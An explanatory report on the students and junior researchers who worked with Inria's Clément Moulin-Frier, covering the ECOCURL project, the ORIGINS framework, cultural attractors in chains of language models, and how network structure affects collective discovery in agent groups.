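# Clément Moulin-Frier's students and junior researchers, and their work on cultural evolution and open-ended AI

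## Who worked with Moulin-Frier, and on what programme

Clément Moulin-Frier is a researcher at Inria, France's national institute for digital science, who uses simulated populations of learning agents to study how skills, communication and culture arise. He joined Inria's Flowers team in Bordeaux as a permanent researcher in October 2019 and moved to the BioTiC team in Lyon in 2025. While he was at Flowers, doctoral students, a postdoc, engineers and interns worked with him on how texts change as language models pass them on, how groups of agents share discoveries, and how simulated worlds can keep producing new forms. The five most relevant to this report are Eleni Nisioti, Jérémy Perez, Gautier Hamon, Erwan Plantec and Corentin Léger.

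Moulin-Frier's own career helps explain the mixture of subjects. In his curriculum vitae, Moulin-Frier (2020) lists a doctorate at Grenoble on how communication systems emerge in populations of simulated speakers, then a first stay at Flowers from 2012 to 2014, working on curiosity in robots under Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. He then did a postdoc in Barcelona on robots and social behaviour, followed by two years at Cogitai, an American company that built software that learns continually. He had therefore worked on speech, curiosity and social interaction before any of the five arrived. Oudeyer has also co-authored papers with all five.

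### Who held which post

"Doctoral student" fits two of the five, Hamon and Perez.

Hamon's doctorate was part of ECOCURL, a project that Moulin-Frier led with a grant from the French National Research Agency. It was the only thesis the grant paid for, according to the project's report, *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon (2025) investigated what makes a simulated world open-ended, meaning able to keep producing new and often more complex forms or skills without a fixed end point, as natural evolution has done for billions of years. The thesis begins with a lifeless grid where simple local rules produce structures that move and hold together, then turns to populations that alter their surroundings, and finally to groups that learn to explore when the surroundings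 keep changing. Moulin-Frier was the sole director, and Hamon defended on 17 March 2025. Université de Bordeaux's announcement, *Phd defense on 17-03-2025* (2025), still lists Bordeaux as Moulin-Frier's centre, so he presumably moved to Lyon later that year.

Perez enrolled on 20 September 2023 and was still working on the doctorate in spring 2026. Its subject is cultural evolution, the change over time of socially transmitted information such as stories, skills and norms. The term also refers to the field that studies this change. In *Relier la théorie de l'évolution culturelle aux concepts et modèles*, Perez (2023) proposed an exchange between that field and artificial intelligence. Existing models of cultural evolution do not represent well how individuals explore, and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to gain more reward, has tools for this. Large language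 models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to prompts, take in cultural content and produce new cultural content, so they might represent people more realistically in simulations. In return, the theory of cultural evolution might help to predict what happens to a society once machines produce, select and pass on part of its culture. The French register of theses lists only Moulin-Frier as director, but ECOCURL's report also lists a co-director, Maxime Derex of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse, a specialist in human cultural evolution.

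Nisioti joined Moulin-Frier's group as a postdoc, not as a student. She came to Bordeaux in 2020 from the University of Essex, with a doctorate on reinforcement learning in wireless networks. Her *Curriculum Vitæ* lists the postdoc from 2020 to 2022, then a post as a contract researcher under him until 2023. ECOCURL funded six months of her time as a research engineer, probably within that second post. Her duties included supervising master's students in the group.

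Léger joined in May 2023 as an intern shared between Flowers and Mnemosyne, another Inria team in Bordeaux, and stayed on as a research engineer from December. ECOCURL funded twelve months of the engineering post. During the internship, Léger worked on evolving reservoirs, which are recurrent neural networks whose internal connections are generated from a few settings instead of being trained individually. As an engineer, Léger built much of the software that others used: a simulator for large populations of agents, and a program for tracking how texts change as LLMs rewrite them over many generations.

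Plantec's role is the least clear. He is first author of the Flow-Lenia paper, which won the best paper award at the 2023 Artificial Life conference. Flow-Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a local rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. Plantec is not listed among the people who held paid posts under ECOCURL. The grant also covered four unnamed master's interns, and he may have been one of them, but this is a guess. He now gives his position as doctoral candidate at the IT University of Copenhagen.

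Moulin-Frier also co-supervised Tristan Karch, who worked on emergent communication, and Mayalen Etcheverry, who worked on automated discovery. Both defended their doctoral theses in 2023. Timothé Boulet, Marko Cvjetko and Bastien Morel were still writing theirs in spring 2026, as was Perez.

| Person | Position at Flowers | Research line | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleni Nisioti | Postdoc 2020–2022, contract researcher 2022–2023 | Discovery in groups; ecology and evolution of agents | Postdoc, IT University of Copenhagen |
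| Gautier Hamon | Doctoral student, defended March 2025 | Cellular automata; evolving and learning populations | Robotics (employer not stated) |
| Jérémy Perez | Doctoral student from September 2023 | Cultural evolution, with LLMs and with people | Doctorate ongoing in spring 2026 |
| Corentin Léger | Intern, then research engineer from December 2023 | Evolved reservoirs; software for LLM experiments | Not known |
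| Erwan Plantec | Not documented | Flow-Lenia | Doctoral candidate, IT University of Copenhagen |

Two of the five, Nisioti and Plantec, ended up at the IT University of Copenhagen. Nisioti's staff page there, *Eleni Nisioti*, lists both as co-investigators on GROW-AI, a project that Sebastian Risi leads on machines that learn rapidly in unfamiliar environments. The European Commission funds it from 2023 to 2027. Risi also works with Moulin-Frier on collective innovation. Hamon spent three months in 2024 at Ricard Solé's complex-systems laboratory in Barcelona. After the thesis defence, Hamon turned mostly to reinforcement learning for robots, including vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements.

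### ECOCURL and its change of direction

ECOCURL began with two questions: under what conditions do populations of artificial agents develop complex communication, and how can that communication help them build up an open-ended stock of cooperative skills? Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had already seen signalling arise as a by-product when agents learned a shared task, but only in simple environments where the designers had fixed a single task in advance.

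The Flowers team worked on a different kind of agent, the autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end"), which sets its own goals and learns to reach them out of intrinsic motivation. The team had already built individual agents of this kind, including one that used language to imagine goals it had not yet met. Moulin-Frier planned to put a population of them together. He expected curiosity to encourage communication, and the environment and the agents' cognitive architecture to shape its form. He also expected compositional communication, in which parts combine into new messages, to support increasingly difficult cooperation. The proposal's third hypothesis already extended as far as cultural evolution among machines.

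Curious agents, which choose their own goals, can struggle to cooperate. Some goals need two agents at once, and agents that choose independently seldom pick the same one. With ten equally likely goals, two agents match a tenth of the time. In a 2023 paper that Hamon summarises, Elias Masquil, Nisioti, Hamon and Moulin-Frier tested this on cooperative navigation tasks. Agents that set their goals separately failed to master the full range of tasks, but ensuring that a group pursued the same cooperative goal fixed the problem. The four then designed the Goal-coordination game, in which agents communicate while each still maximises its own reward. The agents came to align their goals without anyone imposing it, and performed as well as a centrally trained baseline that guaranteed alignment. ECOCURL's summary for general readers describes communication as "a solution to the coordination problem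 created by curiosity itself".

That answers the first question at a small scale. The project's report leaves open whether the same mechanism works with many agents or with richer goals. The evidence on compositional communication also comes from separate systems. In one, an "architect" that knows the goal but cannot act guides a "builder" that can act but does not know the goal. In another, from work Karch led, agents develop a shared language of drawings. Both communication protocols also worked in new cases. But neither system has a population whose language keeps growing along with its skills.

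The project changed considerably over the same few years, for several reasons. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones, let the group model evolution and individual learning together. Faster simulation on graphics processors made very large populations practical. The original plan was to end with a few agents in a three-dimensional, Minecraft-like world, but this took a lot of computing power and was a poor fit for the questions the group had come to care about, which depended much more on the number of agents than on how detailed the world was. The group replaced it with Vivarium, the two-dimensional simulator that Léger worked on.

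The largest change came from using LLMs as agents, since they already had a compositional language and were cheap enough to run in large controlled experiments. Perez, Léger and others began to pass texts along chains of LLMs and to vary which models received which outputs, while Nisioti had groups of LLMs play a game of invention. Part of this work grew out of Hack1Robo, a series of hackathons that Moulin-Frier helped to start in 2023. The collaboration with Derex, from the same period, added a specialist in human culture.

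The LLM work fits poorly with ECOCURL's original case for emergent communication, which was that language should grow out of what agents do together in a world. The project contrasted this with methods that extract the structure of language from a fixed body of text, which is how LLMs are trained. According to ECOCURL's report, LLM agents have no bodies and inherit their command of language from their training, and reconciling the two approaches is an open problem. The switch to LLMs is still easy to defend on practical grounds, because researchers can study how stories or norms change in a population without waiting for simulated agents to evolve something worth passing on. But the experiments then bear on how culture changes once language exists, and provide little evidence about where language comes from, which was the project's first question.

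The other departure, into artificial life, is closer in method to the original work. An algorithm that drives an agent to try out varied goals can also search through the rules of a cellular automaton for ones that produce varied patterns. Hamon, Plantec and Etcheverry worked on this, and it led to some of the project's most visible successes, including the Flow-Lenia award and an article in *Science Advances*. The report describes it as a distant extension of the original plan.

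### The ORIGINS framework

If anything unites these directions, it is a framework called ORIGINS. The name was first used for an Inria grant for 2020 to 2022, "Grounding AI in the Origins of Human Behavior", which paid for a two-year postdoc; Nisioti's first post at Flowers matches it in subject and dates. Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier gave an early statement of the idea in *Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (2021). They drew on human behavioural ecology, which explains human behaviour as a set of adaptive responses to major changes in the species' ecological niche. They argued that researchers who wanted machines to keep acquiring skills indefinitely had rarely considered what kind of environment had produced that ability in people.

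Moulin-Frier set out the full version a year later in a habilitation thesis, *The Ecology of Open-Ended Skill Acquisition* (2022), due for defence on 7 December 2022. A habilitation qualifies a French academic to direct doctoral research. The thesis is about the human ability to keep inventing new problems and learning to solve them. Cognitive science and artificial intelligence both tend to study this ability within one individual's lifetime. Moulin-Frier objected that ecology, evolution and culture must have shaped it over much longer periods.

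The framework has three levels:

1. Complex environments, and the pressure that agents put on one another, favour the evolution of autotelic agents, whose curiosity leads them to new niches and skills.
2. Those agents explore, cooperate and compete, and in doing so build up a shared culture: a growing repertoire of behaviours that they learn from each other, including technology, communication and social organisation.
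3. Once the repertoire is rich enough it feeds back. It makes the environment more complex, along with the agents' cognitive abilities and their dealings with each other, and these changes in turn add to the culture.

The third level is where open-endedness is supposed to come from, since each round of the loop sets up the next.

The five people's work is spread unevenly across these levels. For the defence, Moulin-Frier picked two contributions to illustrate each of three questions that parallel the levels. The two on the ecological conditions for skill acquisition had Nisioti and Hamon as first authors. The two on how a shared culture gets started, the middle question, were his own first-author papers from 2013 and 2015, on simulated vocal learning and speech. The two on the role of culture in keeping skills growing had Cédric Colas, another Flowers researcher, and Nisioti as first authors.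 The research direction was Moulin-Frier's before Nisioti's first papers on it, since it was already in the title of the ORIGINS grant, but much of the recent evidence came from work that his junior colleagues led.

That evidence has gaps, including a large one at the first level. In most of ECOCURL's experiments with autotelic agents, the designers built the curiosity in, whereas in the framework it is supposed to evolve. The closest exception is a preliminary study in Hamon's thesis, in which agents were trained by meta-reinforcement learning in a world where items combine into new items. They showed "proto-intrinsic motivation", as ECOCURL's report puts it, although nothing rewarded them for curiosity as such. No one has yet combined the three levels in a single simulation, which would need a changing environment, artificial evolution of bodies and brains, agents that reshape their surroundings,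 and influence that passes from one generation to the next. Even then it would be hard to tell whether the loop had worked, because the field has no general measure of open-endedness, and in each of its studies the group devised new metrics after seeing what the simulation had produced.

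## How texts change as language models pass them on

People who retell a story alter it, and different people often alter it in the same direction. Researchers in cultural evolution disagree about how much this matters. The Californian school treats stories and skills somewhat like genes, in that people copy some variants more than others and those variants spread. The Parisian school puts more weight on the alterations. Its cultural attraction theory, which goes back to the anthropologist Dan Sperber in the 1980s, holds that people tend to change what they hear in particular directions. A story can then drift towards a stable form, called a cultural attractor, without anyone choosing that form over others. If there is an attractor, versions that start out very different should end up similar.

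The Californian school has long used computer models to make predictions, while the Parisian school has relied mainly on experiments and historical records, because it is hard to write an equation for how a human mind changes a story. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) used LLMs as stand-ins for people, as Perez's thesis proposal had suggested. The results could be useful even if LLMs resemble people poorly, since LLMs already write part of what people read.

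### The 2024 framework

The project began at the Hack1Robo hackathon, and three of the paper's seven authors came from outside Inria. Their software has three main settings. A network determines which agents read each other's stories. A transformation prompt gives each agent instructions for using the stories it receives, such as combining two of them into a new one. An agent's prompt can also begin with a personality, such as being very imaginative. In the first generation, every agent answers the same opening request, such as "Tell me a story". From then on, each agent receives the transformation prompt and its neighbours' latest stories, and writes its own.

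The simplest network is a transmission chain, in which each participant receives material from the previous one, reworks it and passes it on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932, using human participants. In a chain of 50 LLM agents, a story changed in bursts and was passed on unaltered between them. From generation 14 to 41 it stayed within a narrow range of variants, which may indicate an attractor. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after the first few generations. Experiments and models of human culture have also produced bursts and pauses, but the LLM result comes from a single chain.

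The authors then ran groups of 10 agents for 10 generations, five times for each setting. In one network, every agent read every other agent's stories. Another had two tight cliques, and the third was a circle in which agents read only their neighbors' stories. Stories grew more alike in all three, fastest in the fully connected network and slowest in the circle. Only a prompt telling agents to write stories as different as possible from those they received stopped the group from becoming uniform. A group that was half "creative" and half "not creative" behaved more like an all-creative group than like an average of the two types.

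Perez and colleagues call these results preliminary. They also take the network result, which matches earlier work on human groups, as confirmation that LLM populations are an adequate tool for generating hypotheses about human culture. This seems too strong, because almost any agents that blend what their neighbours wrote will become uniform sooner if everyone is a neighbour, however little they resemble people. The similarity measure is also crude. It compares the words in two stories, so the same plot told in different words counts as a different story.

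### The Telephone Game

The next paper, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), returned to the simple chain and studied it much more thoroughly. It appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain had 50 steps. At every step, a fresh copy of the model saw only the previous text and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to create a new one, or continue it. The 20 starting texts were a mix of news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. The researchers ran every combination of model, instruction and starting text five times, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

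The authors scored every text automatically on four properties:

- Toxicity, from 0 to 1, is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful.
- Positivity, from −1 to 1, comes from a list of words with positive or negative associations.
- Difficulty depends on sentence length and the share of long words, and roughly corresponds to the years of schooling a reader needs.
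- Length is the number of characters.

One starting text was an angry message to a former friend who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message still ended the friendship, but much more politely. When the model instead wrote a new text inspired by the previous one each time, the 50th was a short essay on authentic relationships. When it continued the previous text each time, the 50th read like a eulogy.

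To measure this kind of drift, the authors plotted each chain's final score against its initial score and fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

Here *I* is the line's intercept and *s* its slope. Suppose that the final text now starts another 50-step chain, and that the same line still applies. One value stays where it is, namely the *x* for which *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*. Solving for *x* gives the attractor's position, *I* / (1 − *s*). Every other value moves so that its distance from this point shrinks or grows by a factor of *s*. After *k* chains the value is

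position + *s*^*k* × (initial value − position)

which closes in on the position whenever *s* lies between −1 and 1. The authors define the attractor's strength as 1 − *s*, the share of the remaining distance that one chain removes.

For example, if positivity has *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, its attractor is at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 moves to 0.3 after one chain of 50 rewritings and to 0.46 after a second, so its distance from the attractor falls from 1 to 0.2 and then to 0.04.

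Attraction was stronger in less constrained tasks. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the researchers asked Llama3-8B for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again meant stronger attraction, except for length. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, strengthened attraction in rephrasing and inspiration but not in continuation.

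Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties. Whatever the starting text, toxicity scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero. This may be partly due to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a "base" model into one that follows instructions. The researchers compared base and fine-tuned versions of two models, and the fine-tuned versions seemed to have stronger attractors for toxicity and weaker ones for difficulty. They suggest that fine-tuning strengthens an attractor where people's preferences are strong and uniform, and weakens it where preferences vary. This is only a reasonable guess, because it is based on two models.

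The main patterns held when the authors used 100 starting texts and when they worded the instructions in five other ways, though they ran both checks only on Llama3-8B. One of the null results, that there is no clear difference between models in where text length settles, is less reliable. The paper's own plots show GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortening texts while Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. In their statistical analysis, the authors appear to have assumed from the start that models would differ by only a few units, which for length means a few characters, and the estimated ranges are about as wide as the range they assumed.

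### What the fitted line leaves out

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in all 72 combinations of model, task and property, but their definition is broad. Any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor, so the only exceptions are cases where differences between the starting texts persist in full or grow. A model that ignored its input and wrote something random each time would have a slope of about zero, because its final score would be unrelated to the initial one. The formula would then give an attractor of full strength at the average score, although the texts never settled anywhere. A low slope shows that the final score depends little on the initial one. The formula leaves out the spread of the scores, which is needed to tell whether the texts have gathered around a particular value.

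The spread of scores matters for positivity in the two Llama models because their scores ended up in two clusters. The method fits a straight line, which has only one fixed point when its slope is below 1. It therefore reports a single attractor, which may lie between the clusters, where there are few texts.

The researchers checked their method by fitting the line again using only the first 10 steps of each chain, then comparing the predicted attractors with the texts at step 50. Scores had moved in the predicted direction, and they seemed to bunch more tightly where the predicted strength was greater. But the comparison was made by eye, and one predicted attractor fell outside the range of the plot. The check is decent evidence that early drift continues in the same direction, but weaker evidence that it stops at a particular point.

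In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, which cites the paper, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it usually fell into a short loop. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When word choice was partly random, chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. Neither pattern is a fixed point, but the results don't contradict the Telephone Game, since swapping "begin" for "start" hardly changes a text's positivity or length.

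The Telephone Game also lacks a comparison with a process that alters texts without an LLM. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) made such a comparison for computer programs in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had an LLM, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, make chains of 300 successive changes to a small program, and kept every valid result regardless of quality. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. A traditional method, which replaces a random part of the program with a new random part, did not converge to a comparable degree. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the LLM rather than from repeated change, at least in the very small programming language they used.

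### Inherited language, selection and retraining

Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield put an LLM in a transmission chain in 2023, before Perez's group did. They found that the model favoured much the same content as people do, including gender stereotypes, negative information and threats. In the Telephone Game, looser tasks made texts more positive. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which kinds of information survive, while Perez's group measured the tone of the whole text. Perez's group mainly added much longer chains, a comparison of several models and an estimate of where texts end up.

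In both studies the agents already had their language from training, a limitation acknowledged in ECOCURL's report. More recent LLMs can at least develop new languages by building on what they learned in training. In *GlossoGen* (2026), LLM agents did this and passed some of the new languages on, including to agents that could not have constructed them alone. This is closer to ECOCURL's original question about how communication arises.

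The chains also lack selection, which the Californian school considers central. Every text goes on to the next agent, even if it is dull or garbled. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) likens the group's story experiments to its own neutral condition, in which no agent has an advantage over another. Outside the laboratory, people share some texts and ignore most, which could counteract or reinforce the models' drift.

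In the Telephone Game, the models never change. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) instead trained new models on earlier models' output. Oudeyer was an author, but Moulin-Frier was not. In each of 20 generations, a fresh model of between one and two billion parameters learned from a pool of posts. The researchers then added the model's own posts to the pool, together with some new human ones. With one set of tweets, almost nothing changed when a sixteenth of the added material was synthetic. Quality and diversity fell as the synthetic share rose, and the losses levelled off once that share reached about a half.

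How much the texts deteriorated depended heavily on the human data. The experiments covered 1,600 of these loops, using 800 clusters of posts from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia. Deterioration tended to be worse when the posts had a more varied vocabulary and milder when they were of higher quality. A wider range of meanings also went with less deterioration in most of the significant results. In models trained on all three sites, only three of the 21 significant relationships linked one site's data to changes in another's. Parts of the internet might therefore drift separately, even if the same models learn from all of them.

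Their experiment with tweets by US senators fits the attractor idea well. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing collections became more moderate, moderately left-wing ones moved further left, and moderately right-wing ones crossed over to the left. A single attractor slightly left of neutral would produce all these shifts. This interpretation is not in the paper, and the evidence comes from small models, one country's politics and an LLM's judgement of political lean.

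The clearest test of selection so far also comes from retraining. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) repeatedly trained two seven-billion-parameter models on generated text and measured how systematically sentence structure matched meaning. This measure rose for three generations but had fallen well below its starting level by the tenth. Discarding 30% of the text at random did not help, but discarding the 30% that scored worst on tests of whether a reader could recover the content kept the measure above its starting level. Guo and colleagues cite Perez's work only in passing and draw mainly on older research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

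### Newer models and the case for multi-turn testing

Perez and colleagues argue from the Telephone Game that a model's first output is not enough to predict its behaviour over many steps. Their statistical tests support this, since in most combinations the scores moved steadily further from their values after one step, particularly in the looser tasks. This matters in practice because developers typically fine-tune a model on people's ratings of single replies, and most benchmarks also score single replies, but people use models in long conversations and connect them to one another.

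In the paper's most striking example, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step but much more toxic after nine, so a developer who tested only once might pick the wrong model. The evidence for this example is weaker, because the reversal comes from one of the 20 starting texts, when the models were told to take inspiration from it. Across all the texts, the paper's analysis found no reliable difference between any two models in the level at which toxicity settles.

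Factual accuracy may be a better reason to test models over many steps. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) cite the Telephone Game paper and note that it did not cover translation or factual accuracy. They had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. With Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load fell and wrecked a passing car became a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. Translating through French caused far less distortion. A lower temperature and a stricter prompt also reduced it, which fits the finding that more constrained tasks have weaker attractors.

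All six models in the Telephone Game are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on current ones. The closest evidence suggests that convergence still occurs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converged when working with programs. When Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, some sentences still recurred.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tested more recent models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Grok 4.1 and Qwen 3.5. They do not cite Perez's work, so they seem to have reached their result independently. They staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, using seven models according to the abstract and ten according to the methods section. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation ended in a region characteristic of that model. These regions are much looser than the Telephone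 Game's attractors. For five of the eight models analysed in detail, responses on different topics were further apart at the end than at the beginning.

Ko and Geiping also cite a case that supports multi-turn testing better than the toxicity example does. In 2025 Anthropic reported that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. A test of single replies would probably have missed this shift.

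Models also behave differently with another model than with a copy of themselves, so testing them only against themselves is not enough. When two different models debated, their final positions were on average 24% closer together than when each debated its own copy. The influence was uneven, with Claude 4.5 Haiku moving about a quarter of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint and GPT-4.1 nano about two thirds. The Telephone Game reports a small earlier experiment in its appendix, in which Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns in the same chain. The chain's attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors, but not always, so even a good measurement of each model alone would not have been enough to predict the result.

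## How groups of agents share discoveries

When every LLM agent in a group reads every other agent's stories, the stories soon become alike. This can hinder a group that is trying to invent things, because agents who all know the same things have little left to combine. In three papers, Moulin-Frier and several junior colleagues studied which pattern of sharing helps a group discover most, using agents that combine items to make new ones.

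### The experiment with people

The idea came from research on people. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, had 144 students in Montpellier develop remedies for a virtual virus. The students played in groups of six for 72 rounds. In each round a player mixed three ingredients and scored points for how well the mixture worked. Everyone began with the same six ingredients, and the best mixtures unlocked new ones along two branches:

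```
A1 → A2 → A3 ─┐
              ├─→ fourth-level ingredients
B1 → B2 → B3 ─┘
```

A player could follow either branch alone as far as its third ingredient, but the fourth level required A3 and B3 together.

Suppose one player finds A1 first. Mixtures with A1 now score higher than anything else the group has seen, so the others adopt it. Soon they all have A2, and anyone who goes back to look for B1 loses points while searching. The group reaches A3 and gets stuck because nobody has B3. In almost 70% of cases, the students did copy a useful new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery.

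In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each round. The other groups each consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 rounds, players saw only their partner's results, and then they took turns visiting another pair for three rounds. This is called dynamic connectivity, in which members mostly work in small subgroups and sometimes exchange information between them.

None of the 12 fully connected groups found both A3 and B3. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups (58.3%) did, and all seven reached the fourth level. The fully connected groups did better early on, but on average they had produced their best remedy by round 35. Isolation did not guarantee variety, since in three of the five partly connected groups that failed to find both, all three pairs had happened to follow the same branch.

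The experiment changed both the number of contacts and their timing, so we can't tell which mattered more. The result also depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment in which better-connected groups did better, but its players searched a map and could jump to any point, so no early choice could trap them. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review this literature in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* and conclude that dense networks suit problems where steady improvement leads to the best solution, while sparser ones suit problems with many dead ends that look promising. Copying was easy in the remedy game, but Derex and Boyd expect that small isolated groups in the real world would lose skills, so an intermediate level of connection is probably best.

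### SAPIENS: learners that share memories

Researchers who train many RL agents together have usually connected all of them. Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022), in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, tested whether this causes the same trouble as it did for the students. Their system, SAPIENS, has ten agents, each with a neural network that estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. It works as follows:

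1. Each agent plays its own copy of a game, so the agents never meet or compete.
2. It stores its moves and their results in a memory called a replay buffer.
3. At the end of a game it may draw a random sample from this memory and add it to a neighbour's. Each neighbour gets a different sample.
4. Every agent learns from random samples of its own memory, which now also contains other agents' experiences.

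The agents therefore don't imitate each other directly. They learn from what happened to their neighbours as if it had happened to them.

The researchers varied which agents shared with each other. In the full network, every agent shared with all the others. In the ring, agents shared only with those next to them. The "small-world" network had mostly local links and a few long-distance ones. In the dynamic network, agents worked in five pairs, and occasionally one agent at a time visited another pair. For comparison, the researchers ran ten agents that shared nothing, a single agent, and two standard methods, A2C and Ape-X, in which ten workers feed a single learner.

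All of them played three games built in Wordcraft, a text-based environment inspired by the online game Little Alchemy 2. The first game had a single path of inventions. The second had two paths that each ended in a modest reward, but an agent could earn more by going partway along both and combining the results. The third had ten paths, only one of which led to the highest reward. The table shows how often at least one agent in the group found the best solution over 20 trials.

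| Network | Two merging paths | Best of ten paths |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 65% | 60% |
| No sharing | 40% | 0% |
| Small-world | 30% | 10% |
| Single agent | 30% | 0% |
| Ring | 20% | 10% |
| Full | 0% | 0% |

The paper's appendix gives 75% instead of 65% for the dynamic network. On the merging paths, A2C never succeeded and Ape-X succeeded in 5% of trials. On the single path, almost every method succeeded, and sharing had no clear benefit.

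These results are strong evidence against fully connecting agents in games with dead ends. Fully connected groups still failed with 50 agents, while sparser networks improved as they grew. Differences in the agents' memories may explain this. On the single path, full sharing gave each agent the most varied memory, but it also made the agents' memories so similar that the group as a whole had the least variety.

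The evidence for dynamic connectivity is less consistent. In the merging-paths game, its lead over no sharing was not statistically significant, and the researchers had tuned the length and frequency of visits on that same game. The ten-path result is more convincing because the dynamic network clearly beat both no sharing and the other ways of sharing. However, the frequent short visits that worked best with ten paths worked badly with merging paths, where they mixed the group too soon.

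In an additional test, agents favoured memories that their own learning algorithm ranked as most important, instead of sending random ones. Performance fell in every group that shared, so the choice of memories mattered as well as the network. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that memories important to the sender may not be important to the receiver.

### Language models play Little Alchemy 2

SAPIENS agents know nothing about the world, so "fire" and "water" are only labels to them. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024) replaced these agents with LLMs and used the recipes of the real Little Alchemy 2. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and can eventually make hundreds of the game's 720 items. The recipes roughly follow common sense, and they branch and rejoin as Derex and Boyd's did. Making wool, for instance, requires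 both scissors and sheep, which come from separate lines of inventions.

The researchers first tested GPT-3.5 turbo and Llama 2 alone. When asked to make a particular item that was one step away, GPT-3.5 turbo succeeded in 90% of the easiest tasks. When random strings replaced the item names, its success rate fell to 50%, so the model was using its knowledge of what the words mean. But when it had no target and 200 steps to find as many items as it could, it did about as well as an agent that combined items at random. Llama 2 did worse, making only six items on average, largely because it kept repeating itself.

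Other researchers gave newer LLMs 500 turns each at the same game in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025). Most of these models also explored worse than people, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better. It found 177 elements, compared with a human average of 42 and 35 for GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the models chose items. Most favoured items they had seldom used, whereas o1, like people, also favoured items likely to lead to many further combinations.

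Nisioti and colleagues ran the group experiments with six copies of GPT-3.5 turbo. Each agent's prompt listed the combinations its neighbours had tried and whether each had worked. In one condition all six agents were neighbours, and in the other they worked in three pairs, with visits between pairs lasting 50 steps.

The agents copied each other poorly. An agent often hadn't made an item long after a neighbour had, even though the recipe was in its prompt. The number of these uncopied items grew over the game and was higher in the fully connected groups, perhaps because their prompts were longer. With this imperfect copying, the researchers saw no difference between dynamic and full connectivity.

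The dynamic groups did better only after the researchers added a perfect copying mechanism, which put each new item straight into every neighbour's inventory. The abstract reports the advantage without this condition, which makes the finding sound more general than it is. Groups of agents that combined items at random and could also use their neighbours' items showed the same advantage. The result therefore seems to depend on the game and the copying rule, and hardly at all on the agents being language models.

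Slow copying could explain why the network made no difference, though the 2024 experiment didn't test this. A group gets stuck on one branch when its members quickly adopt the same discovery, and these agents copied slowly. Hemmatian and colleagues cite the experiment alongside research on people in which partial copying preserved exploration.

### Rules that depend on what agents know

A network determines which agents share with each other, and a dynamic network also determines when, but neither accounts for what the agents know. Suppose one agent has just become the first to make steam. In a network, the recipe spreads only if that agent has a neighbour at that moment and happens to send that memory. A better rule might send the recipe immediately to every agent that lacks steam.

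In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), including Nisioti, Moulin-Frier and Derex, turned this idea into a search for better sharing rules. Ten agents play Little Alchemy 2 for 150 steps, each trying one combination per step and remembering every attempt, including failures. The sharing rule, a short Python program, then determines which memories go to which agents. It has access to every agent's items and memories but not to the game's recipe book, and it cannot control the agents' actions.

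The group's score is the number of different elements that at least one agent has made. An agent that receives a recipe can use the recipe's ingredients and result for one turn. It keeps only what it makes itself, so a rule can't raise the score by handing out finished items. An agent can take in at most 20 memories per step, so a rule has to be selective.

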